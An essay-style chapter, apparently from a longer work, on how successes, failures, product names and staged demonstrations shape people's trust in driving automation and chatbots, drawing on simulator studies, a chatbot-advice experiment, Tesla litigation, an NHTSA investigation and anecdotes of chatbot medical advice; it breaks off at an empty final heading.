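The psychologist Paul Slovic made the best-known case that failures move trust more than successes in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993). He asked college students how much imaginary news reports about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news moved their trust much more than good news. Slovic called this the asymmetry principle, meaning that trust is easier to destroy than to create.

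One of Slovic's explanations was that bad events tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good management consists mostly of days when nothing happens. This doesn't apply to a save like Joshua Brown's, which is as definite as a crash. Slovic also thought that people find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. This could well apply to saves, since viewers may suspect that a rescue video is an advertisement.

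Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) found a similar reaction to computer forecasts in *Algorithm Aversion*. People who had seen an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

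Giving more weight to failures need not be an error, though, as the example of Dana, the imaginary car buyer, showed. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard formula for how an ideal learner would revise her belief about an AI. Suppose she starts out thinking that it is right with probability *p*, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already watched it *S* times. After *c* successes and *f* failures, her belief should be

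(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

With *S* set at 10, a single event has these effects:

| Starting belief | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 18.2% |

Under this formula, someone who starts with 80 per cent confidence in a system should lose four times as much from a failure as she gains from a success. The ratio is reversed for a sceptic who starts at 20 per cent. If failures move trust more in an experiment, that may therefore show only that people expected the system to work. A genuine rescue that people come across by chance should also raise trust most among those who had little to begin with.

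### A hazard on the fourth drive

*Whose Drive Is It Anyway?* (Mishler, 2019), a master's thesis at Old Dominion University, tested how a success and a failure in the same situation affect drivers' trust. In the study, 122 students each took seven short drives in a simulated car that steered and braked for itself. They had to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. They rated their trust on a 1-to-7 questionnaire after a demonstration and again after each drive.

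The automation made no mistakes on six of the drives. Near the end of the fourth drive, roadworks blocked the car's lane. For 38 students, the car changed lanes to avoid the roadworks. For another 42, it beeped to tell the driver to take over, about six seconds before it would have reached the roadworks. For the remaining 42, it gave no warning and kept going.

Trust had risen over the first three drives. It did not change when the car avoided the roadworks, but it fell both when the car asked the driver to take over and when it failed without warning. Three more faultless drives restored only part of the lost trust. Mishler had expected the silent failure to reduce trust more than the takeover request, but the difference was not statistically significant. The loss of trust after the takeover request was somewhat unwarranted, because the car detected a situation it could not handle and gave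 enough warning for 41 of the 42 drivers to avoid a crash. Of the drivers who got no warning, 26 crashed.

At first sight, these results count heavily against the idea that saves cause overtrust. Mishler describes the students' initial trust as moderate, so there should have been room on the scale for a success to raise it. But trust in the group that saw no errors stopped rising during the experiment, so trust may already have been as high as a success could push it. Perhaps people will trust an unfamiliar car only so much after 40 minutes, however well it drives.

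A better reply is that the students probably didn't see the lane change as a rescue. Each drive included about five potential hazards, such as merging cars and pedestrians, so the car had already dealt with about 15 before the fourth drive. Steering around roadworks would have looked routine. Mishler suggests that students may not have noticed some of the hazards, and the questionnaires had no question about whether they thought the car had saved them. The students in the silent-failure group, by contrast, either crashed or had to prevent a crash themselves.

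The experiment therefore compared a routine success with a dramatic failure. It is good evidence that one more routine success adds little to trust, but the swerve was not routine, at least to Brown. An experiment on the effect of a rescue would need the car to save the driver from a danger that she had noticed and could not have escaped by herself.

*Do you trust me?* comes closer to such a rescue. After a couple of hours on public roads, drivers were in a test vehicle when it swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly came into view. An experimenter in the back seat was imitating the automation. Most drivers did not intervene. They may have trusted the car, or they may have been too surprised to react. The researchers did not measure trust with a questionnaire, so we can learn little from the result about whether the swerve changed drivers' trust.

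The damage a failure does to trust may also be short-lived. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that let them watch YouTube while it drove. Eight times during each drive, they asked the drivers how much they trusted the system. On the last drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust fell immediately but later recovered in full, unlike in Mishler's experiment. Drivers watched the road more when the failure began and went back to watching it less as soon as it ended.

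This matters for the objection because bad experiences can protect people from relying on a system too much only if they stay cautious afterwards. If a driver looks up when her car swerves but then goes back to her video, she is no better prepared for the next swerve.

### Narrow escapes that reduce trust

A person who experiences a near miss can see it as a failure. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (Proctor, 2023) describes trials that Jaguar Land Rover ran between 2016 and 2018. In one, 25 people each took nine rides alone in a driverless pod that travelled at up to about 6 mph. On the fifth ride, the pod drove towards what looked like a solid wall, stopped abruptly about 15 cm away and then lost power.

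The passengers' trust in the pod dropped sharply after the incident, although they could have credited it with avoiding a collision. They seem to have judged the event correctly, since the pod had created the danger itself. But their trust recovered on the next rides, and by the seventh it was higher than before the incident.

Another 25 people met the wall on their first ride. Their trust fell by about the same amount but took around seven rides to return to its starting level, although both groups reported the same trust after nine rides. Proctor suggests that people who had had several good rides may have dismissed the incident as a glitch. If so, a record of success can make people discount a later warning, even if each success adds little to their trust at the time. But these were small pilot trials, and Ebinger and colleagues found that the timing of a failure did not change its effect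 on trust.

*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (2025) measured trust by where drivers held their hands as well as by questionnaire. In a simulator, 25 drivers each went through eight near misses at junctions and on highways, in which an experimenter drove the other car towards the point of collision. The researchers recorded the drivers' hand positions from 1.5 seconds before a collision alert to half a second after it, and treated a higher position on the wheel as a sign of lower trust.

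The drivers' hands moved up slightly as the danger approached. The researchers interpret this as a loss of trust, but the change accounted for only about 0.06 per cent of the variation in hand position. Its statistical significance is also doubtful, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.03 but the corrected degrees of freedom printed beside it imply about 0.08. Drivers who see another car coming might also raise their hands to get ready to steer, however much they trust the automation.

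The position of drivers' hands was mostly unrelated to the trust they reported afterwards. Drivers who had to supervise the car held their hands higher than those who only had to be ready to take over, but the two groups reported similar trust. The experimenters had told the supervising drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which could explain the difference in hand position. The analysis had no group that drove without near misses, so it can't show whether eight near misses raise or lower trust.

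### Advice that is always wrong

Drivers are very likely to notice when their car hits roadworks or stops just short of a wall, but a chatbot's wrong answer can look exactly like a right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test how people respond to such errors.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. The questions were so tricky that students did no better than chance. Each participant then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. The adviser was usually a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or not. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows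 how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Participants learned the right answers | Adviser right four times | Right twice, wrong twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, chatbot | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, chatbot | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
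| 3, one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first experiment, 123 students found out the right answer after each conversation, and the adviser's record made a clear difference. Even so, after it had been wrong four times in a row, 61 per cent followed it on the fifth question. The researchers had chosen a question that each student was unsure about, and they calculated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. These students had noticed the adviser's failures and lowered their trust, rating their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

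The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never learned the right answers. About nine in ten switched answers on the last question, regardless of the adviser's record. In the first four conversations, the always-wrong adviser changed students' minds in 53 per cent of disagreements, compared with 83 per cent for the always-right adviser. So the students resisted some of the bad arguments but did not become more suspicious of the adviser itself.

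The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to learn the right answers or not. The final test was also harder for the adviser, because the student had answered the last question correctly and with great confidence. Fewer students switched, but the adviser's record again mattered only when students learned the right answers. (The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance.) Students who received a one-line hint instead of a conversation followed it much less often, but with feedback they too relied more on a source with a good record.

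In the fourth experiment, 263 decision-makers recruited online took advice from either a newer chatbot or another participant, and all of them learned the right answers. In the first conversation, before the adviser had any track record, 83 per cent of those who disagreed with the chatbot switched to its answer, compared with 50 per cent of those who disagreed with a human adviser. Jones and colleagues did not tell people which kind of adviser they had, but 94 per cent of those who talked to the chatbot guessed correctly. The researchers conclude that trust in chatbots starts high, and that people lose it rather than gain it.

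These results allow a rough estimate of how much more a known failure counted than a success. The 83 per cent is not a fair starting point, because the adviser was right more often in those first conversations than in the final ones. Where it was equally likely to be right or wrong, 74 per cent of people switched in the first conversation. After four successes the figure was 90 per cent, and after two successes and two failures it was 55 per cent. If each success adds *s* points and each failure takes away *f*, then

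4*s* = 90 − 74 = 16, so *s* = 4,

2*f* − 2*s* = 74 − 55 = 19, so *f* = 13.5.

On this estimate, a failure counted a little over three times as much as a success. The calculation assumes that the effects simply add up, and successes may look weaker than they are because 90 per cent leaves little room for improvement. The asymmetry also looks reasonable, because an ideal learner who began by thinking the adviser was right three-quarters of the time would give a failure three times the weight of a success.

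Real chatbots are not told to mislead their users, and hardly any would be wrong four times out of four. The participants also gained nothing by being accurate, and may have argued less stubbornly than they would about their own health or money. These conditions probably made them follow bad advice more readily than people usually would. The conditions are less likely to explain why the adviser's record mattered only when people learned the answers, since neither the participants who got feedback nor those who didn't had anything to gain.

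### Beliefs that do not move

Even clear feedback often leaves people's stated beliefs unchanged. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. On each of 30 trials, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be correct in future.

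In 67 per cent of cases, the estimate did not change. Surprise strongly predicted whether it would. For a person who thought the AI was right 80 per cent of the time, a failure was four times as far from her expectation as a success. According to one of the regressions, this difference alone would make the odds of a change about 2.2 times higher after a failure. When Biswas and colleagues compared equally surprising successes and failures, the odds of a change were still 12 per cent lower after a success. So failures seem to have some extra influence, but it is small compared with the effect of surprise.

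Some people may have learned something without changing their answers. A person might leave the slider alone because their confidence has only slipped from 80 to 78, or because they are tired of answering the same question. But the people who never changed their estimates were off by 30 percentage points on average at the end, compared with 21 for everyone else, so they had not simply been right from the start.

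People may also change their beliefs without changing their behaviour. Biswas and colleagues describe this as a separate problem but did not test whether it occurred. Better evidence comes from the students in the first chatbot experiment, who gave their adviser a poor rating and followed its advice anyway.

### Failures that nobody notices

The asymmetry principle and the chatbot experiments are compatible if failures greatly reduce trust when people notice them but often go unnoticed. *Under pressure*, a simulator study of automated cars, compared a ransomware attack, which the driver could hardly overlook, with turn signals that silently stopped working. The attack reduced trust more, though perhaps partly because ransomware is more alarming than a broken turn signal.

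An example with invented numbers shows how much noticing failures could matter. Suppose a failure lowers a user's trust three times as much as a success raises it, and she mistakes any failure she doesn't notice for a success. If she notices every failure, her trust will fall whenever the system fails more than once in four uses. If she notices only one in five, her trust will rise even if the system fails every time. In 100 uses, she will notice 20 failures and mistake the other 80 for successes, and the 20 failures will offset only 60 of those apparent successes.

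Drivers get better feedback than this on many of a car's mistakes, because they can feel it brake late or drift out of its lane. But they get no feedback on a weakness that has not yet affected how the car drives. Brown, for example, had no such warning before his crash that Autopilot could not detect a crossing trailer.

People who don't use such cars, by contrast, learn about failures mainly from the news. AAA's polls of American drivers fit Slovic's principle fairly well. In late 2017, 63 per cent said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. By the spring of 2018, after one of Uber's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, this had risen to 73 per cent. In early 2025, about six in ten were still afraid and 13 per cent said they would trust such a car. The polls can't show that the death caused the rise. A comparable test of rescues would need polls taken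 before and after a famous one.

People's fear of driverless cars is also weak evidence of how closely they watch a car they are supposed to supervise. In surveys, many regular users of partial driving automation say they are comfortable treating it as if it could drive itself. The wider public can therefore trust automation too little while many regular users trust it too much.

A rescue clip could therefore affect viewers differently. Someone who knows self-driving cars only from reports of crashes could change her mind the most, but the clip may only make her less afraid of a car she doesn't own. A regular user who already expects the car to cope will be less surprised by the clip. It may add little to her trust, but she could act on that added trust by looking away from the road on her next drive.

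## Product names, advertising and staged demonstrations

Drivers form expectations of a system before it has helped or failed them, partly from its name and how its maker presents it. The best controlled evidence on this comes from *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in which two groups were given different descriptions of the same car.

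### One car with two names

None of the 90 participants had driven a car with partial driving automation. They all used the same Cadillac, with its badges covered. Its system, Super Cruise, steers and controls speed on mapped highways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel while a camera checks that they are looking ahead. The system can't swerve or respond properly to many common hazards. Half the participants learned about it under the name AutonoDrive and half under the name DriveAssist. In each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system on a highway.

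Both versions contained the same safety information and nothing false, but the emphasis differed. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with their hands behind their head, while the DriveAssist driver's hands rested near the wheel. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded enthusiastic about what the system could do, then read its limitations quickly in a flat voice.

Before driving, 88 of the 90 correctly said that they would have to watch the road and be ready to take over at all times. But when Singer and Jenness described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident in all eight that the car would avoid the crash by itself. This group was also more willing to eat or hold a phone while using the system.

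Participants then drove about 31 miles on a quiet highway with a researcher beside them.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Hands away from the wheel, soon after first switching on | 61% | 81% |
| Hands away from the wheel, whole drive | 77% | 88% |
| Feet away from the pedals, whole drive | 54% | 70% |
| Took over 5 seconds to respond when the system handed back control | 6% | 23% |
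| Knew after the drive that the system ignores vehicles at its sides | 84% | 44% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the hands-off figures show confidence rather than misuse. The slow responses would matter more for safety, and they came when the car reached the edge of its mapped area and handed back control with a beep and a flashing red light, but no advance notice. Singer and Jenness had decided to count any response over four seconds as too slow, and on that measure drivers given the two names did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's fact sheet, *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), lists the five-second gap as a key finding but omits this test result. Researchers often told people to take the wheel,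 so some drivers may also have been waiting for that instruction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that emphasis changes what people believe about a system and how they sit while using it, but weak evidence that it slows their response when they have to act.

How people learned about the system affected their response times. Those who had ridden along on a demonstration, and so had already watched the system work for several miles, were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds (p = 0.043). They also kept their feet away from the pedals 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the booklet group and 49 per cent for the video group (p = 0.002). With so many comparisons in one experiment, the first result could easily be due to chance, but the evidence for the difference in foot position is much stronger.

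After the drive, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the DriveAssist group about only three of the eight collisions. The AutonoDrive group's answers had not changed significantly, but the DriveAssist group had become more confident about five of the eight. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly believed that the car would slow down for a tight curve if they had set its speed too high rose from 27 to 62 per cent, although nothing on the drive had tested this. Singer and Jenness suggest that a generally good impression of the drive made the drivers more confident about situations they had never met.

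Drivers can also lose trust in a system when they experience its flaws. Singer and Jenness describe an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, in which some drivers were told nothing about the problems of a cruise-control system. These drivers trusted it less after each drive, and eventually trusted it less than drivers who had received an accurate description. A company that oversells a product may therefore lose trust in the end if the faults are obvious, but may not if they are rare.

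### What the introduction does to attention

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) found clearer effects on behaviour in a German driving simulator. Their 40 participants read an introduction meant to either raise or lower their trust in an automated car, then drove for 17 minutes while doing another task. Drivers who had read the favourable introduction looked more at the task and less at the road. When the car reached an obstacle it could not handle, they took over about 1.2 seconds later on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did.

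The simulated car had a Level 3 system, which monitors the road until it signals the driver to take over, so looking away was not in itself a mistake. Neither this experiment nor the American one had a group with a neutral introduction, so the results could mean that praise made people careless, that warnings made them careful, or both. In the American experiment, the questions about the car's abilities help to settle this, because they had correct answers and the AutonoDrive group got more of them wrong.

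Singer and Jenness changed the name, wording, pictures and tone at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the name alone mattered. Many people in the AutonoDrive group saw that the name exaggerated what the system could do, but the group still overestimated the system.

Surveys of owners are even harder to interpret. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems. It found that 53 per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. IIHS suggests that marketing contributed to the gap. Commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, whereas the name ProPILOT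 Assist implies that the system helps the driver.

But owners choose their cars, and a person who wants to be driven has good reason to buy the system whose advertisements show people clapping. The three groups of owners also differed in age and sex, and only Super Cruise let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long. The names alone do not explain the order well, since "Autopilot" suggests more automation than "Super Cruise" does.

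### The best of ten takes

A company that films a demonstration can keep trying until it works. Suppose a system completes the demonstration with probability *p* on each attempt, and the crew makes *n* attempts. The probability that every attempt fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one clean take is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the system succeeds three times in ten and the crew films ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent.

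| Success rate per attempt | Clean take in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |

If Dana, the imaginary car buyer, watches a single live attempt succeed, she has fairly useful evidence, which favours a system that works 90 per cent of the time over one that works 30 per cent of the time by 3 to 1. A film of the best of ten attempts favours the better system by only 1.03 to 1. If the company told her that one attempt in ten had worked, she could make a reasonable guess at the success rate, but companies rarely publish that number.

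The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If a car always fails at the same junction, filming it fifty times will not produce a successful run. In practice the crew would choose another route or adjust the software for that junction. Either change would raise the success rate for the film, but perhaps not for driving elsewhere.

A capable system can still have a low success rate in a long demonstration, because it has many chances to fail. A car that handles each manoeuvre correctly 95 per cent of the time will get through 20 in a row only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Its makers could honestly call it quite capable and still need several takes to film a successful run. A customer who made the same trip every day would have to step in on nearly two trips out of three.

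### Three demonstrations

In October 2016, five months after Joshua Brown's death, Tesla published a video of a Model X driving through Californian suburbs to the company's offices, where it parked. An opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Ashok Elluswamy, who later became director of Autopilot software, testified about how the video was made in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in 2022, and Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. He said that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, and that drivers had taken control during practice runs. He also said that when Tesla tried to show the car parking with nobody inside, a test car hit a fence in the company's car park.

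Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, rather than what customers could buy at the time. The footage showed a car driving itself along a real route, so it was evidence that this was possible. But without knowing about the special map and the practice runs, viewers could not judge how likely the car was to repeat the drive or do the same on another road.

Google's video of December 2023 misled people in a different way. It appeared to show Gemini, the company's new AI model, talking with a person while watching what they drew and did. Google acknowledged that it had made the video by giving the model still images and written prompts. In one scene, Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from three silent hand gestures. In the written version it published, Google gave the model pictures of all three gestures at once and a hint that they were part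 of a game.

Google had noted under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, said that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what products built with the model could be like. The repeated-takes formula doesn't describe this case, because even if Gemini had succeeded with the still images every time, the viewer would have been watching an easier task presented as a harder one. The viewer would have needed a different test to judge how well Gemini could follow live video.

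In June 2024, Apple demonstrated a more personal version of its Siri assistant, which it then advertised on television. In March 2025 it postponed the feature and withdrew the advertisement. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in June 2025 that the demonstration had shown real, working software, but that the feature had not been reliable enough to release. If so, Apple overestimated how soon the feature would work reliably.

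Apple had not released this version of Siri, so nobody could rely on it too heavily, and the harm was to people who bought a phone for it. Tesla's video carried more risk of misplaced reliance because Tesla owners could already switch on a less capable system than the one shown. No experiment has measured whether these videos changed anyone's behaviour. The closest substitute is the ride-along demonstration in the Cadillac, which was a real drive with no special effects.

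### Owners' clips as advertising

Tesla also gets publicity from its customers. According to a court decision that Tushnet (2025) discusses in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, the company does not pay for traditional advertising. It reaches buyers through its website, YouTube, Instagram, sales events, newsletters and Elon Musk's personal account. Musk shared Brown's clip on that account, and Tesla published the story of the drive to hospital in Georgia.

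A clip that a company shares has been selected twice, because owners mostly post their successes and the company then picks the ones it likes best. A viewer may still trust it more than an ordinary advertisement, since the person in it is a customer. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, advises that people will probably take a customer's story in an advertisement as typical, and that a company should say what customers can generally expect if it isn't. For a rescue, that would mean publishing how often the system successfully handles such an emergency. It is less clear how the advice applies when a chief executive reposts a stranger's video with a few words of praise.

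Companies can also turn favourable statistics into slogans. In a letter on Tesla's safety data, Senator Markey's office complains that the company's finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving "10x safer" than one driven by a person, while Musk displayed a chart claiming 85 per cent fewer crashes. The first claim is stronger, since a tenfold improvement means 90 per cent fewer crashes. A car with 85 per cent fewer crashes is less than seven times safer. Either improvement would be remarkable if the comparison is fair.

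Some Californian buyers sued Tesla over its promises about self-driving. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drivers Can Pursue Class Action Over Self-Driving Claims, Judge Rules* (2025) reports that Judge Rita Lin let two groups of them pursue a class action. One shared question was whether Tesla had failed to "demonstrate a long-distance autonomous drive with any of its vehicles". The ruling came nearly nine years after the video of the Model X. The judge also thought thousands of people had probably seen the company's claims on its website. An appeals court has since undone the class action, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*, but that does not decide whether the claims were true.

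### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, objected to the names themselves. It alleged that from May 2021 Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" on its website and said there that the system was designed to make trips with no action from the person in the driver's seat. The cars needed a driver then and still did in 2025.

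An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the judge's findings on 16 December but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin. Tesla had already changed the other name at issue to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

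California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026) announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January. Electrek (2026) points out that this also steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, which costs 99 dollars a month.

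The department's announcement removed the threat of suspension but did not end the dispute. On 13 February Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the department "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The company also disputes the department's proof about consumers. The AAA experiment gives the department some support because it shows that a slanted presentation can create false beliefs even when every statement is accurate. But it tested an invented name together with pictures and other wording, so it can't show how many people the word "Autopilot" misled.

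The Californian decision was about whether the terms were misleading, and the department did not have to show that they had caused a crash. A jury in Florida had considered the harder question of causation a few months earlier.

### The Key Largo verdict and Tesla's defence

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and out stargazing, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

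The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, leading McGee to expect it to prevent such a crash. Their lead lawyer attacked the name "Autopilot" in his closing argument. McGee testified that he felt the system had "failed him" (Tesla North, *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict*, 2025). The jury also saw recovered data showing that Autopilot had plotted a path straight through the couple.

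On 1 August 2025 the jury held McGee mostly responsible but put a third of the blame on Tesla, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated in July, lists the appeal as pending.

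Tesla said after the trial that the driver, McGee, was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, while he searched for his phone. In its challenge to the verdict, the company wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing, and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible in a case where the jury mainly blamed the driver.

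Tesla also points out that it tells drivers, in its manuals and warnings, to pay attention and be ready to take over. The AAA experiment partly supports this defence. Nearly everyone in it understood the driver's duty, including those who had learned about AutonoDrive, so a flattering name does not stop people from understanding a clear instruction. But drivers can know that they must supervise the car and still be badly wrong about when they will need to take over. Over half of the AutonoDrive group thought the car would respond to vehicles at its sides, although they had been told in training that it wouldn't.

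McGee's testimony is weaker evidence that marketing caused the crash than the size of the verdict might suggest. A driver who has killed someone has a motive to say that he trusted the machine. McGee had also used Autopilot before, and trouble-free miles could have given him the same confidence without any advertising. The jury found that Tesla shared the blame, but that finding doesn't show which of the plaintiffs' arguments persuaded it. The verdict does show that a manufacturer can be held partly liable even when the driver was at fault, since a jury can find that the driver behaved recklessly and that the company made this more likely.

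### The federal investigation

Glare, fog and dust can blind the cameras that Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on. The system should detect this and warn the driver, who may otherwise discover the problem too late. NHTSA opened an investigation into the problem in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

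In the first crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's system either missed common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The investigation has since grown to nine crashes. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene.

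The letter also includes a request for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. The title suggests that somebody at the company saw the value of radar, but it doesn't show what any tests found, and the document might concern a narrow set of conditions. NHTSA has asked for the test records behind it.

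NHTSA is also examining Tesla's marketing. It listed 15 statements by the company and Musk, including one about driving in blizzards, and asked whether each implied more automation than the system provides, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which relays Electrek's reporting. The agency is also asking about a 2024 change that turned the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. A driver may be less likely to take over if she expects the car to cope with a blizzard and the alert is easy to miss.

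After Tesla asked for more time, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for several of the questions, including those about the radar document and the nine crashes. A separate investigation concerns traffic violations with Full Self-Driving engaged, such as failures to respond properly to signals and signs.

Tesla can reply that it has told drivers to supervise at all times, and that a driver who is watching the road will see fog or glare for herself. This is a reasonable answer for thick fog, but less convincing for low sun or thin dust. In those conditions she might notice the bad light but still see the car ahead clearly, and have no reason to suspect that her own car's cameras no longer detect it.

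## Stories of lives saved by chatbots

Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), a report from the American radio network NPR, describes an increasingly common kind of online anecdote, in which someone asks ChatGPT about a symptom and gets lifesaving advice. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, tells the story of Flavio Adamo, who is known for posting AI demonstrations. He described a worsening pain to ChatGPT, which told him to go to hospital immediately. A doctor said he would have lost an organ if he had come 30 minutes later, and Adamo posted that "AI literally saved me".

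Other stories involve chronic illnesses that doctors had struggled to explain. In late 2025 the New York Times asked people how they used AI for their health, and hundreds replied. The resulting article, also published in The Star as *Doctors couldn’t help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026), describes women with such illnesses. Patty Costello had suffered bouts of nausea and fatigue for more than a decade when ChatGPT gave her nine possible diagnoses. An allergist confirmed one, an immune disorder called mast cell activation syndrome, and she estimates that medication has made her about 80 per cent better. Caroline Gamwell, a physical therapist with chronic pain, asked for ten possible diagnoses. One was a vascular disease, which a medical procedure confirmed, and she has had no symptoms since surgery.

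Gamwell described her pain in precise medical terms and knew enough to reject many of ChatGPT's suggestions. According to the article, many of the successes came from people with medical expertise. Her story is therefore good evidence of what a physical therapist can do with a chatbot. Someone without her training would have had a list of mostly wrong diagnoses and no easy way to find the right one.

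### Bethany Crystal's case

Bethany Crystal, who runs a consulting business in New York, woke from a nap with red spots all over her legs. ChatGPT told her she needed "immediate evaluation for possible bleeding risk". Doctors eventually diagnosed immune thrombocytopenic purpura, a rare autoimmune disorder that can leave the blood short of the platelets it needs to clot. By Crystal's account, ChatGPT's insistence may be the only reason she reached the emergency room in time.

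To count her case as a save, we need evidence that harm was coming, that the chatbot prevented it and that nothing else would have. Her diagnosis suggests that harm was possible, because a person with very few platelets can bleed dangerously. But many people with the disorder never have a serious bleed, so her platelet count would show how close she came to one.

The second premise is easier to check here than it was for Joshua Brown's swerve, because a saved chat records exactly what the chatbot advised and when. ChatGPT gave the right advice, and doctors provided the care.

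The third premise has the least support. Crystal was already worried enough to ask about the spots. Without a chatbot, she might have searched the web, phoned a doctor, or waited until she began to bleed. Her own claim, that ChatGPT may have made the difference, seems about as strong as the evidence allows.

### OpenAI's patient stories

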